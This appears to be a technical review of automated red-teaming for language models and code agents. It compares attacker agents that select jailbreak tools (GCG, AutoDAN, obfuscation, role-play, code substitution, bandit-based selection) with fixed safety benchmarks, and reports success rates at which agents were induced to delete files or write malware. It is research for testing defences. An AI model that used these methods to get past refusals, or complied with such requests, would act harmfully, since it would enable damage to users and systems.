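# Red-teaming agents that select attack tools, compared with fixed test suites

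## Fixed test suites, attack tools and the agents that use them

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before somebody hostile does. *RedCodeAgent*, a Microsoft research blog post, says that computer security researchers do this by simulating real-world attacks. With a language model, the attack is usually text. The tester sends a request that the model should refuse, such as a request for malware, and records whether the model complies. If it refuses, the tester can try a jailbreak, which means rewording the request, disguising it or surrounding it with other text until the model complies.

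Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) noted in *HarmBench* that companies were relying on people to red-team models by hand, and that no team of people could cover everything a model might encounter. Automated red-teaming takes two main forms. A fixed test suite is a set of prompts written in advance and sent unchanged to every system under test. A tool-selecting attacker is a language-model agent that has several methods of rewriting prompts, chooses which to apply in each case, and tries again after a failure.

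### Why code agents raise the stakes

A code agent can carry out a harmful request itself, whereas a chatbot that complies with one produces harmful text that a person must still act on. The agent consists of a language model and an execution harness, the software that gives the model access to files, commands and tools, so it can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. *RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists deleted files and leaked data among the possible consequences.

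The system under test, or target agent, is therefore the pair of model and harness. The choice of harness can change how many attacks succeed. In *RedEvoAgent*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent the same unmodified attack prompts to the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash in two commercial coding harnesses. The model carried out 83.9% of them in Anthropic's Claude Code and 97.1% in OpenAI's Codex.

Safety training for chat may not carry over to agents either. Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) found in *AgentHarm* that many leading models of the time complied with openly malicious agent tasks without a jailbreak. In the RedCode experiments on 19 code agents, the agents were more likely to carry out a risky operation when the prompt described it in ordinary language than when the prompt contained the code.

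Running code also changes what counts as a successful attack. As Microsoft points out in its post, the target has to write a program that works and causes the intended harm, so an attack that merely avoids a refusal may achieve nothing.

### The suites

RedCode-Exec, one of RedCode's two halves, tests whether an agent will run harmful code. Guo's team took 12 risk scenarios from earlier safety benchmarks and 13 from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws, and wrote one seed program for each. GPT-4 and Mistral-Large then produced variants, and the team kept 30 per scenario after checking by hand that each one ran and had its harmful effect. Translations into Bash (a command language) and plain English brought the total to 4,050 prompts. Each case runs in an isolated container, and a script then checks the result, for example by testing whether a file that the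 prompt said to delete is still there.

The experiments with tool-selecting attackers use a slightly different version, which has 27 scenarios with 30 plain-language cases each, for a total of 810 cases (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025, *RedCodeAgent*).

RedCode-Gen tests whether an agent will write malware. Its 160 prompts cover eight malware families, and each gives the opening of a function and a description of what it should do.

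*RMCBench* (Chen, Ning and colleagues, 2024) also tests whether models will produce malicious code, using 473 prompts. Of these, 282 describe a program in words, at three levels. Level 1 names the malicious purpose (80 prompts). Level 2 describes the same sort of function without words that reveal the purpose (102). Level 3 wraps Level 2 prompts in published jailbreak templates (100). Across 11 models, the average refusal rate was 60.80% at Level 1, 28.43% at Level 2 and 36.18% at Level 3, so the models refused reworded prompts less often without the templates than with them. The RedCodeAgent experiments use 182 of the prompts, the same number as Levels 1 and 2 combined. This suggests that they leave out the ready-made jailbreaks, as a fair baseline would require.

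HarmBench is broader and mostly concerns chat. It lists 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 involving images, and provides a standard procedure for scoring any attack method on them. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used it to test its own attacker, which selects among tools. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is based instead on the rules that developers face. Its 5,694 prompts cover 314 risk categories extracted from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies.

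The last two suites test agents that use many kinds of tools. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests ten agents in settings such as finance and e-commerce, using 400 attack tasks. An attack succeeds if the agent calls a malicious function that the tester has added to its toolkit. These functions are called "attack tools" in ASB, but in work on tool-selecting attackers, the term means a method that rewrites or extends a test prompt to make the target more likely to comply.

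AgentHarm has 110 base tasks in 11 categories of harm, including fraud and harassment. Each task has four versions, which vary in detail and in whether they include a hint, for a total of 440. A task requires two to eight different tools, all harmless imitations. Andriushchenko and colleagues acknowledge that using imitations makes the tasks easier and less realistic.

| Suite | Size as published | Use with a tool-selecting attacker | What decides success |
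|---|---|---|---|
| RedCode-Exec | 4,050 prompts, 25 scenarios | 810 cases, 27 scenarios (RedCodeAgent) | Script that inspects the container and the output |
| RedCode-Gen | 160 prompts | All 160 (RedCodeAgent) | Language model |
| RMCBench | 473 prompts | 182 (RedCodeAgent) | Keyword matching |
| HarmBench | 510 behaviours | Source of goals (AutoRedTeamer) | Trained classifier; text matching for copyright |
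| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 prompts | Its 314 risk categories (AutoRedTeamer) | GPT-4o, with instructions for each category |
| Agent Security Bench | 400 attack tasks | 400, of which 280 for the final test (RedEvoAgent) | Text search for the attacker's goal |
| AgentHarm | 440 tasks | 208, of which 148 for the final test (RedEvoAgent) | Hand-written checks with partial credit |

### What fixed suites are good for

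The main advantage of a fixed suite is that two laboratories can run it and compare their results. Mazeika and colleagues found that earlier papers on automated red teaming used at least nine different evaluation set-ups, with little overlap in the methods compared, which makes their results hard to compare. Changing one neglected setting, the number of tokens (word fragments) that the target may generate before the judge looks at its answer, could change the success rate by up to 30%. HarmBench fixes this number at 512.

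A fixed suite is also useful for regression testing, in which a developer reruns old tests after every change to check that nothing has got worse. If the prompts and scoring stay constant, a large change in the score probably reflects a change in the target. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) singles out HarmBench's reproducible scoring as useful for repeated safety training.

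Fixed suites are also cheap to run. In 2024, one run of AgentHarm's public test set took about ten minutes and cost $1 to $4 with GPT-4o as the agent, plus at most 50 cents for the judge.

The weaknesses of fixed test suites also come from the fact that they don't change. Published prompts can leak into training data, which is why Andriushchenko and colleagues withheld 30% of their tasks. Zhou and colleagues object that a static suite cannot adapt to new attacks and so loses relevance over time. They were proposing a replacement, but critics who were not proposing one make related points. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) faults AIR-Bench's underlying framework for testing models in isolation and in single exchanges, and for not establishing how a score translates into risk in deployment.

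A fixed suite can also omit whole categories of risk. Zeng and colleagues compared HarmBench with 45 mid-level risk categories from regulations and company policies and found that it covered 12. Choosing attack tools well doesn't improve coverage if the attacker takes its goals from a fixed suite, as RedCodeAgent does. It starts from the same 810 cases and changes only how it pursues them. AutoRedTeamer can also write new test cases from a broad risk category, so a comparison between it and a fixed suite may involve different goals as well as different attacks.

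### The families of attack tool

Most of the tools in these attackers' toolboxes date from 2023 and 2024. Researchers built them to attack chatbots, one method at a time.

The first attack tools were gradient optimisers. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which adds a string of tokens to the end of a request. GCG uses the model's gradients to estimate which substitutions in that string would make the reply more likely to begin with agreement to the request. It then tests a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. The resulting string usually looks like gibberish.

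Learned generators are language models that produce such additions directly. In *AmpleGCG*, Liao and Sun (2024) trained one on GCG's successful outputs. It could generate 200 candidates in about four seconds, while GCG could take hours to produce one. In *AdvPrompter*, Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024) trained another to write readable additions, which are harder to filter out.

Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidate prompts and makes new prompts from the better ones. *AutoDAN* (2023) does this with a genetic algorithm that works at more than one level of the text. It needs less computation than GCG, but its computing needs are still a limitation.

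The other families rely on the meaning or appearance of the request. A template is ready-made text into which the tester inserts a request. Role-play rewriting uses a language model to recast the request as part of a fictional scene. Obfuscation scrambles the wording to make the harmful part less obvious, and the target has to reconstruct it. *FlipAttack* (2024) is the usual example of obfuscation.

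Code substitution is newer and specific to code agents. Guo and colleagues added it to RedCodeAgent in 2025. A second model writes a different program with the same effect as the one the target refused to run. The substitution works against a harness that blocks a list of commands, because an unlisted command may do the same job.

Some of these attack tools have become less effective with age. In the 2026 RedEvoAgent experiments, GCG, AmpleGCG and AutoDAN often did worse than sending the original prompt with no attack tool at all. Zhang's team suggests that commercial coding agents refuse more often because the added text looks more unusual than the plain request. Obfuscation and role-play worked better. Attackers are also no longer limited to choosing among finished tools, since the coding agents in *RedDarwin* (2026) can modify the attack programs they select.

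### Measuring an attack

Suppose a tester has ten goals, each to make a code agent delete a particular file in a sealed test environment. The tester sends ten plain requests. The agent refuses four, responds to three with programs that crash, and deletes the files in the other three. The attack success rate, the share of goals for which the target did the harmful thing, is 30%. The rejection rate, the share that it explicitly refused, is 40%.

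Now the tester applies an attack tool to all ten requests. The agent refuses one, crashes on six and deletes three files. The rejection rate falls to 10%, but the attack success rate stays at 30%. MetaGPT, a framework in which several models write software together, showed a similar gap in the RedCodeAgent experiments. It refused only 2.47% of unmodified test prompts, yet the attack succeeded on only 24.98%.

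The judge is whatever decides that an attack succeeded: a script, a keyword list, a model or a person. In the example it is a script that checks whether the file has gone. A keyword list that counted every reply without an apology as a success would have reported 60% for the plain requests and 90% for the altered ones. Mazeika and colleagues write the success rate as

ASR = (1/*N*) Σ *c*(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*)

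where *x*ᵢ is one of *N* test prompts, *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the target's output, *y* is the harmful behaviour, and *c* is the judge, which returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. AgentHarm's main score does not fit this formula. It averages partial credit, so a score of 20% could mean that the agent finished a fifth of the tasks or that it got a fifth of the way through all of them.

The attacks a tester can use also depend on their access to the target. With black-box access, the tester can only send text and read the replies, while white-box access includes the model's parameters. GCG requires the parameters, which are not available for a commercial product. The tester in the example would therefore use a transfer attack, which means downloading an open model, running GCG on it, and sending the resulting text to the real target in the hope that it works there too.

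Attacks optimised on one model can work on others. Zou and colleagues optimised their additions on small open models and reported success rates of up to 84% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 2.1% against Claude. Relying on transfer also puts the older tools at a disadvantage in recent comparisons. In the RedEvoAgent experiments, GCG and AutoDAN optimised their attacks on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, before the attacks were tried on commercial harnesses running 2026 models. The tools' poor performance there is weak evidence of what they could do with direct access.

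### Two versions of the claim

Guo and colleagues argue in the RedCodeAgent paper that an agent choosing among attack tools exposes more failures than a fixed suite, and that it does so because of how it chooses. They describe static benchmarks as inadequate and credit their attacker with picking the most effective tools and combinations for each input. The claim is plausible because attacks vary in how well they work on different targets. HarmBench compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences and found none that worked well against all of them, and Zhang and colleagues saw the same uneven pattern in 2026 across pairs of models and harnesses. Knowing which tool to use on a given target should therefore help.

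The weaker claim, that more attempts find more failures, requires no agent or choice of tools, and the evidence for it is old and strong. Liao and Sun tested the candidates that GCG generates but normally discards. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model, the candidate that GCG ranked best succeeded on 6 of 30 harmful requests. When they tried every candidate and counted a request as a success if any of them worked, the figure rose to 23 of 30. On a separate set of 100 requests, their trained generator succeeded on 83 with 50 candidates per request, 99 with 200, and all 100 with 1,000.

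A comparison between a tool-selecting attacker and a fixed suite can easily confuse the two claims. The suite sends one prompt per goal, while RedCodeAgent may run for up to 35 iterations on a case, and RedEvoAgent for 20 steps. Both agents also have tools that the suite lacks and see the target's response before trying again. Any of these differences could explain a higher success rate. One-shot success, counted from a single attempt, also differs from best-of-K success, which counts a goal if any of K attempts works.

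If only the weaker claim holds, a developer can replace the agent with a short script that runs every tool on every case. The strong claim holds only if the agent beats that script when both have the same tools and the same attempt budget, meaning the same number of queries, tool calls or seconds per goal.

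## How an agent chooses and applies attack tools

Unlike a script that runs every tool on every case, a tool-selecting attacker decides at each step whether to query the target now or apply a tool first, and which tool to apply. Published designs differ mainly in whether the attacker bases these decisions on examples of past successes, success rates for each tool, or written advice.

### RedCodeAgent's loop

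Guo and colleagues published RedCodeAgent in October 2025 and presented it at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. RedCodeAgent uses GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, as the attacker. In the main experiments, the attacker has five tools: GCG, AmpleGCG, AdvPrompter, AutoDAN and code substitution.

1. The tester supplies a risk scenario (such as deleting sensitive files), a description of the particular task, and a test prompt from the fixed suite.
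2. The software searches a memory of earlier successes and shows the attacker the three that best match the new case.
3. The attacker queries the target with the test prompt. Its instructions tell it to try this prompt before any tool.
4. The target works in an isolated container. A script inspects the result and returns one of three verdicts (rejection, execution failure or success) with a reason, for example that the file is still there.
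5. After a failure, the attacker calls one or more tools, one at a time, and queries the target again with the new prompt. It can go on for up to 35 iterations.
6. After a success, the attacker writes a short reflection on the run, and the software stores the run in memory.

Because of step 3, RedCodeAgent includes the fixed suite. It should score about as high as the suite even if its tools are useless, and any additional successes from the tools raise its score further.

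The reason in step 4 is useful because different failures need different remedies. If the target refused, the attacker can disguise the request, but if the program crashed, the attacker needs to give clearer instructions. Guo's team also found that these reasons helped the attacker keep to its goal. Under its instructions, the attacker must not change the goal, for example by naming a different file, or keep resending a prompt that has failed. It must also try to save time, and the software reports how long each tool call took.

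The attacker model has to be good at calling tools. When Guo's team replaced GPT-4o-mini with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, 35.92% of tool calls failed because of formatting errors, compared with 0.03% for GPT-4o-mini.

Guo and colleagues print one run in full. The task was to write and run a program that gives a remote computer control of the machine. The target refused the first prompt, then refused again after the attacker applied GCG, and again after AmpleGCG. Code substitution produced nothing, because the model behind that tool also refused. The attacker called AmpleGCG a second time, got the same addition as before, and sent it anyway. The target refused again. It was running at temperature 0, which makes a model give much the same answer to the same prompt. The attacker then called AdvPrompter, and the fifth query succeeded. The ten actions took just under five minutes,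 including 109 seconds for the AdvPrompter call. This is only one run, but it shows little sign that the attacker diagnosed why its attempts failed. It worked through four of its five tools, as a script would also have done.

### How the memory picks its examples

A memory entry holds the risk scenario, the task description, a record of every action with the attacker's reason for it, the final verdict and the reflection. To find entries that resemble a new case, the software uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It compares two lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and lower when they diverge. Each entry then gets a score:

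S = S_r + S_t − ρ × L

Here S_r is the similarity between the two risk scenarios, S_t is the similarity between the two task descriptions, and L is the trajectory length (the number of actions in the stored run). The penalty ρ, 0.02 by default, favours successful runs with fewer actions.

In a hypothetical example, Memory A is closer in meaning to the new case than Memory B, but Memory A records a run of 12 actions and Memory B records a run of 3.

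| | S_r | S_t | L | S with ρ = 0 | S with ρ = 0.02 | S with ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory A | 0.95 | 0.85 | 12 | 1.80 | 1.56 | −10.20 |
| Memory B | 0.90 | 0.75 | 3 | 1.65 | 1.59 | −1.35 |

Without a penalty, A ranks first by 0.15. At the default setting, A's nine extra actions lower its score by 0.18, so B ranks first by 0.03. At ρ = 1, the length penalty far outweighs similarity.

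Guo's team tested all three values of ρ on the 810 RedCode-Exec cases. The attack success rate was 70.12% with no penalty, 72.47% at the default and 73.70% at ρ = 1, while the average run shortened from 3.76 actions to 3.60 and then 3.29. The differences in success are small, but they suggest that picking the shortest past successes works at least as well as picking the most similar ones. One reason may be that all the entries were already similar. In the main experiments, the team ran each risk scenario separately, starting each with an empty memory, so every entry came from the same scenario as the new case and S_r could not distinguish between them.

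The memory as a whole seems to help. With the cases in random order, removing it cut the success rate from 70.25% to 61.23% against OpenCodeInterpreter, an open-source code agent, and from 77.78% to 68.02% against a second agent. However, loading 36 chosen successes into the memory at the start brought no improvement. This may be because the attacker mostly learned what tends to work on a given target, which it could learn from almost any of the examples.

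### Changing the method instead of the wording

Four of RedCodeAgent's five tools change only the text around a request. One of them, GCG, optimises only for how the target's reply begins. That objective suits chatbots, because a chatbot that starts to answer has usually complied, but it does not measure whether a code agent's program runs.

Code substitution prompts its second model for another way to achieve the same outcome, preferably with less common functions. Because the intended outcome doesn't change, the same script can check for it.

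Code substitution works only if there is another way to do the task. When the scenario is about one particular dangerous function, the substitute has to keep that function and vary the rest. The second model may also refuse to help, so Guo's team gave the tool three models to try in turn.

The tool returns suggestions, which the attacker has to work into its next prompt. In one file-deletion case, the target refused the plain request, then the same request with a GCG addition. The attacker then put a substitute method and a GCG addition into the same prompt, and the target deleted the file. A script that applies one tool at a time would not test that combination. A longer script could test every pair, since five tools make only ten pairs, but it would need a way to merge the tools' outputs.

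### Success rates for each tool

RedCodeAgent stores only successful attacks in its memory, so the memory can't show how often a tool fails. A tool that succeeded in 40 of 200 tries would have more entries than one that succeeded in 10 of 12, although the second is far more reliable.

AutoRedTeamer, which Zhou and colleagues released in March 2025, records every attempt in a memory with three parts. The first holds earlier test cases and the attacks chosen for them, which the system searches by similarity, much as RedCodeAgent does. The second holds running figures for each attack tool: its success rate, how many queries it takes and how many times the system has used it. The third lists the tools already applied to the current case. The system also tracks how well sequences of tools have worked.

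A language model that the team calls the Strategy Designer reads all this and picks the next tool. It must give a written reason that links the tool to a weakness in the test case. It is also supposed to balance tools with a good record against tools it has hardly tried, but no formula enforces this. The numbers are only advisory, and the model may weigh them badly.

The number of possible tool sequences also grows quickly with their length, which leaves few trials for each. AutoRedTeamer had 12 tools in its experiments, four supplied by people and eight that it wrote itself after reading research papers. The system reworked any new tool that didn't succeed on 30% of a small test set. Twelve tools make 132 ordered pairs and 1,320 ordered triples, and the HarmBench experiment had 240 test prompts, so most sequences can't have had enough trials for a meaningful success rate.

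### Choosing a tool as a bandit problem

Statisticians have studied this kind of choice for decades as the multi-armed bandit problem. A gambler faces several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", with different, unknown odds, and learns about a machine only by playing it. Exploring a doubtful machine leaves fewer plays for the best one found so far. Regret measures how much the gambler loses by not knowing the odds, as the gap between the gambler's winnings and what the best single machine would have paid.

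Suppose an attacker has 100 goals and three tools, which succeed on 60%, 40% and 20% of goals. The attacker doesn't know these rates.

| Approach | Queries | Expected successes | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best tool every time | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Each tool in turn | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| Ten trials of each tool, then the leader | 100 | 54 | 6 |
| All three tools on every goal | 300 | 81 | not comparable |

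In the third row, the trials produce 6 + 4 + 2 = 12 successes, and the best tool then succeeds on 42 of the remaining 70 goals. This assumes that the best tool also does best in the trials, which may not hold with only ten trials per tool. If the 40% tool came out ahead, it would succeed on only 28 of the remaining goals, for a total of about 40, which is no better than taking turns.

The last row is the union of tools. It is 81 if the tools fail independently (1 − 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.808), and 60 if the weaker tools succeed only where the best one does. Regret is measured against the best single tool, not the union, so a bandit algorithm with zero regret may still fall well short of all the tools combined.

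*RedTWIZ* (2025) compares four ways for an attacker with a limited number of interactions to choose tools. Round-robin uses the tools in turn. Epsilon-greedy uses the tool with the best results so far most of the time and a random tool otherwise. UCB (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus to the scores of tools with few trials. Thompson sampling keeps a range of plausible success rates for each tool, draws a value from each range, and uses the tool with the highest value. An untried tool's range runs from 0 to 100%, so it still has a chance of being chosen. As results come in, the ranges narrow and the attacker uses the better tools more often.

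A selection method can drop an effective attack too soon. Against Llama 3.1 8B, round-robin, UCB and Thompson sampling each used one attack 27 to 36 times, and it succeeded 81% to 83% of the time. Epsilon-greedy used the same attack 7 times, with 4 successes. An unlucky start probably made the attack look worse than it was.

The largest test of the idea comes from Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, published in June. They ask whether somebody with no expertise could pick a good jailbreak from the many in circulation. Their attacker has 70 to choose from and 9,036 harmful prompts to learn on. Trying every jailbreak on every prompt would take about 632,000 queries, whereas the bandit uses one jailbreak per prompt and so needs 9,036. It then attacks a separate set of 1,239 prompts with what it has learned. Shukla's team defines regret as a difference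 in success rates:

Regret = ASR of the best single jailbreak in hindsight − ASR of the bandit

In the three-tool example, the gap would be 0.60 − 0.54 = 0.06. For a good algorithm, the gap shrinks towards zero as the number of learning queries grows. One such algorithm, EXP3, keeps a probability for each jailbreak and adjusts it after every result. Its guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses the order of the results.

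Across 15 open-weight models, Shukla and colleagues report a gain of 37% over random choice for Thompson sampling and about 27% for EXP3. They also test a simpler method, which tries all 70 jailbreaks on a small sample of about 129 prompts and then uses only the best one. For one model, the simpler method settled on a jailbreak that succeeded only 5.1% of the time, while Thompson sampling reached 67.2%. But the team had searched for a prompt order that would make the simpler method choose badly. Shuffling the prompts would largely avoid the problem, so this result is weak evidence of how the two methods compare in ordinary use.

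Shukla's team also tested whether choosing a tool based on the individual prompt helps. A contextual bandit uses features of each prompt, so it can learn that one tool suits questions about finance and another suits questions about malware. In an experiment where the algorithms learned on five subject areas and attacked a sixth, Thompson sampling and EXP3, which ignore the prompt's wording, averaged 84.6% and 73.0%. Three contextual algorithms averaged 69.7%, 54.1% and 47.2%. The team isn't sure why they did worse, but suspects the way it represented the prompts. Still, the result counts against tailoring as the source of the gain, since the attacker in this experiment did best by learning which jailbreaks suited the target and using them on every prompt.

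*JailbreakOPT* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), also published in June, uses a library of jailbreak prompts as tools and combines several of them into a single stronger prompt within each case. Across cases, it uses contextual Thompson sampling to guide the choice of tools based on past outcomes. The researchers report more successes in fewer attempts than with single jailbreaks and earlier iterative methods, but those comparisons do not isolate the effect of using context.

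A defender can also learn from a bandit's choices. In *Red-Bandit* (2025), each option is a small add-on that specializes a language model in one style of attack, and the styles the bandit comes to choose most often indicate where the target is weak.

All these algorithms need time to learn. When Shukla's team removed the learning set, so that the bandits started from nothing on the test prompts, the bandits' success rates fell sharply. RedCodeAgent also starts from nothing, and in its main experiments it had only 30 cases per scenario to learn from.

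### Choosing by what has just failed

A bandit without context makes each choice without considering which strategy was tried last. *MAJIC* (Qi, Shao and colleagues, 2025) instead bases the choice on which strategy has just failed. It attacks chat models with five families of rewriting, including role-play and obfuscation. A table gives the probability of trying each strategy next after a given one fails. Because these probabilities depend only on the strategy that just failed, the sequence of choices is a Markov chain.

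Qi's team fills in the table before the attack begins, with 50 harmful requests and a small open model that stands in for the target. For each pair of strategies *i* and *j*, they count how often *j* succeeded on requests where *i* had failed:

A(i, j) = successes of *j* after *i* failed ÷ failures of *i*

A softmax function then turns each row into probabilities by exaggerating the differences and making the row add up to 1. Suppose that in the practice runs, after role-play failed, obfuscation worked 40% of the time, a literary disguise 20%, and a second attempt at role-play 10%. At a softmax temperature of 0.1, the probabilities become 84%, 11% and 4%.

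During the real attack, MAJIC updates the table after each attempt:

M(i, j) ← M(i, j) + α [ r + γ × max M(j, k) − M(i, j) ]

Here *r* is the reward for the attempt, and α sets the size of the correction and shrinks over time. The term with γ gives strategy *j* some credit if a promising strategy *k* tends to come directly after it, even when *j* did not succeed. MAJIC also occasionally moves the whole table slightly towards equal probabilities, so that early bad luck does not permanently rule out a strategy.

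Qi and colleagues compared this method with simpler ways of using the same strategies against GPT-4o. Choosing strategies at random succeeded on 65.2% of requests and using them in a fixed order succeeded on 68.5%, while the full method succeeded on 95.7%.

 

Both the practice runs and the updates during the attack raised the success rate, which was 76.5% without the updates and 70.3% without the practice runs. The full version had up to 40 queries per request, enough for random choice to try every family of strategy several times. The gap between the full version and random choice therefore probably has to do with the order of the strategies, since each new one rewrites a prompt that earlier ones have already changed.

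Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnose Before You Refine*, use more detailed feedback on each reply. Their judge, Jev, is a model that outputs probabilities instead of written verdicts. It estimates the probability that the target engaged with the request, and how specific and complete the answer was. The attacker multiplies the engagement probability by the specificity score. If the product improves and the target is engaging, the attacker works on whichever of specificity and completeness is weaker. Otherwise it switches to an untried strategy, or restarts from the best attempt so far if it has tried them all. The method follows these fixed rules and keeps no success rates from case to case, although it has "bandit" in its name.

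### Which tool deserves the credit

Any attacker that learns from whole runs faces a credit-assignment problem, because a tool that often appears in successful runs may not have caused the success. For example, suppose an attacker tried a template first in each of 20 successful runs. The template worked in 6 of them, and in the other 14 it failed and obfuscation then worked. Counting appearances ranks the template above obfuscation, 20 to 14, although obfuscation produced more than twice as many successes. An attacker that learned from this count would use the template more, which would skew the next count further.

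Written reflections can also misjudge which tool worked. In the run that Guo and colleagues print in full, the attack succeeded directly after the call to AdvPrompter. Yet the attacker's reflection lists AdvPrompter among the tools whose prompts the target rejected, and the memory stores that reflection for later cases.

In RedEvoAgent, which Zhang and colleagues published in August 2026, the attacker follows a short strategy document called an attack skill. The document ranks the tools and gives rules for when to switch between them, and a person can read and check it. Zhang's team argues that this is better than retrieving past runs, which may be irrelevant to the new case, contain wasted steps and take up space in the attacker's context.

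The document starts out empty. The system first runs each of its seven tools alone on the same set of training cases and records the tool's average score. For Agent Security Bench, which has 80 training cases, this takes 560 attacks. The attacker then works through the training cases, choosing tools freely. For each success, the system credits the last tool called before the successful query. In the invented example, obfuscation would get 14 credits and the template 6.

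A stronger model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, reads the runs in batches of eight and proposes changes. The system makes at most six edits to the document, tests the new version on separate validation cases, and keeps it only if it scores strictly higher than the current one. Otherwise, the system keeps the old version and records the failed attempt so that later proposals can avoid the same mistake. This goes on for four rounds. The final score comes from a third set of cases that isn't used in the learning.

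Crediting the last tool is a rough rule, because when two tools work only in combination, the second gets all the credit. MAJIC's update would pass some back to the first. The rule also favours tools that the attacker tries early, because they get the first chance at the easy cases. Testing each tool separately helps to correct for that, and appears to matter more than the credit rule. In one setting, removing the credit rule lowered the success rate from 93.2% to 87.5%, while removing the separate tests lowered it to 76.9%. Much of what the attacker needed to know was how well each tool works on this target, which a script could also measure.

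The validation step uses so few cases that a new version can pass by luck. Agent Security Bench has 40 validation cases, so one case moves the score by 2.5 percentage points, and AgentHarm has only 20. On AgentHarm with MiniMax-M2.5, the fourth round raised the validation score from 18.5% to 28.1%, but the score on the final test cases fell from 28.8% to 20.8%. Zhang's team found that the new document had shifted from trying each tool once towards using two tools repeatedly, which suited the validation cases better than the other cases.

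## Direct comparisons with fixed test cases

The simplest test of a tool-selecting attacker is to send a target the original prompts from a fixed suite, let the attacker work on the same cases, and compare the success rates. Guo and colleagues did this with three suites and two code agents. One was OpenCodeInterpreter, a 2024 agent that runs on a 6.7-billion-parameter model. The other used ReAct, a 2023 design in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, but Guo and colleagues do not name the model behind it. Newer systems have superseded both agents, as well as the 2023 and 2024 products and chat models targeted in the other comparisons.

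### RedCodeAgent on three suites

| Target | Suite | Success, original prompts | Success, RedCodeAgent | Gain (points) | Refused, original prompts | Refused, RedCodeAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeInterpreter | RedCode-Exec | 55.46% | 72.47% | 17.0 | 14.70% | 7.53% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter | RedCode-Gen | 9.38% | 59.11% | 49.7 | 90.00% | 33.95% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter | RMCBench | 18.68% | 69.78% | 51.1 | 81.32% | 30.21% |
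| ReAct agent | RedCode-Exec | 56.67% | 75.93% | 19.3 | 11.36% | 2.96% |
| ReAct agent | RedCode-Gen | 65.62% | 81.52% | 15.9 | 34.38% | 2.50% |
| ReAct agent | RMCBench | 66.48% | 71.42% | 4.9 | 33.52% | 28.58% |

RedCodeAgent succeeded more often than the fixed test cases in all six comparisons. This was expected because it tries the original prompt first, so the size of the gain matters more than its direction. The smallest gain was nine prompts, from 121 to 130 successes out of 182. The largest was on the same suite against the other agent, from 34 to 127.

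Guo's team also reports 55.19% and 54.44% for the original RedCode-Exec prompts on OpenCodeInterpreter, which suggests that a rerun can change the result by about a percentage point. All the gains in the table are larger than that.

### Why the gains vary from 5 points to 51

The gains differ partly because the starting rates differ. If a target already does the harmful thing in 66% of cases, no attacker can add more than 34 points. Dividing each gain by the share of cases that originally failed adjusts for this. Against OpenCodeInterpreter, RedCodeAgent turned a net 38% of the failures on RedCode-Exec into successes, 55% on RedCode-Gen and 63% on RMCBench. Against the ReAct agent, the figures were 44%, 46% and 15%. These shares vary by a factor of about four, compared with a factor of ten for the raw gains.

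Refusals explain much of the remaining difference. OpenCodeInterpreter refused 90% of the RedCode-Gen prompts and 81% of the RMCBench prompts, so nearly all its failures on these two suites were refusals. Most of RedCodeAgent's tools are designed to get past refusals, so they had the most opportunity to help there.

However, OpenCodeInterpreter refused malware requests unusually often. When Guo and colleagues introduced RedCode in 2024, seven of the nine code agents they tested on RedCode-Gen refused fewer than 40% of the prompts. The ReAct agent, which refused 34%, looks more typical of that period, so its 16-point gain is probably a better guide than OpenCodeInterpreter's 50-point gain.

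The pattern was different on RedCode-Exec, where both targets refused fewer than 15% of the prompts, yet RedCodeAgent still raised the success rate by 17 points against OpenCodeInterpreter and 19 against the ReAct agent. Cases that are neither successes nor refusals count as execution failures, where the target tried but the harmful effect didn't occur. Against OpenCodeInterpreter, execution failures fell from 29.84% to 20.00% of cases, while refusals fell from 14.70% to 7.53%. So about 10 of the 17 points came from the drop in execution failures. For the ReAct agent, it was about 11 of the 19 points.

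Among the prompts that the target did not refuse, the success rate rose from about 65% to 78% for both agents. RedCodeAgent may have written clearer instructions after seeing why a program failed, or it may simply have given the target more chances to write a working program.

The starting success rate and the number of refusals don't fully explain how much RedCodeAgent improves results. On the two malware suites, the ReAct agent started with similar success rates (65.62% and 66.48%) and refusal rates of about 34%, but RedCodeAgent raised success by 15.9 points on one and 4.9 on the other. On RedCode-Gen, it nearly eliminated refusals, but about 16% of the prompts then produced neither a refusal nor code that the judge counted as malicious, so about half of the reduction in refusals did not lead to successful attacks.

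On RMCBench, refusals barely changed. The suite judges success by keyword matching, so the gain measures only the fall in refusals, not whether the target wrote anything that works. Both agents ended near 70%, although one started at 19% and the other at 66%. Perhaps 30% of the prompts are too hard for this attacker on either target, or perhaps the keyword list counts some compliant replies as refusals because they contain certain phrases.

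### Why a single tool often did worse than no tool

Guo's team also applied five attack tools separately to three suites and two targets, sending the target one rewritten prompt per case. In 21 of the 30 results, the tool did worse than the original prompt. Seven of the nine improvements were on the two malware suites with OpenCodeInterpreter as the target, which refused more than 80% of the original prompts in those suites.

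The results for OpenCodeInterpreter on RedCode-Exec show how the damage happened.

| Prompts sent | Success | Refused | Execution failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.46% | 14.70% | 29.84% |
| GCG | 54.69% | 12.84% | 32.47% |
| AdvPrompter | 46.42% | 14.57% | 39.01% |
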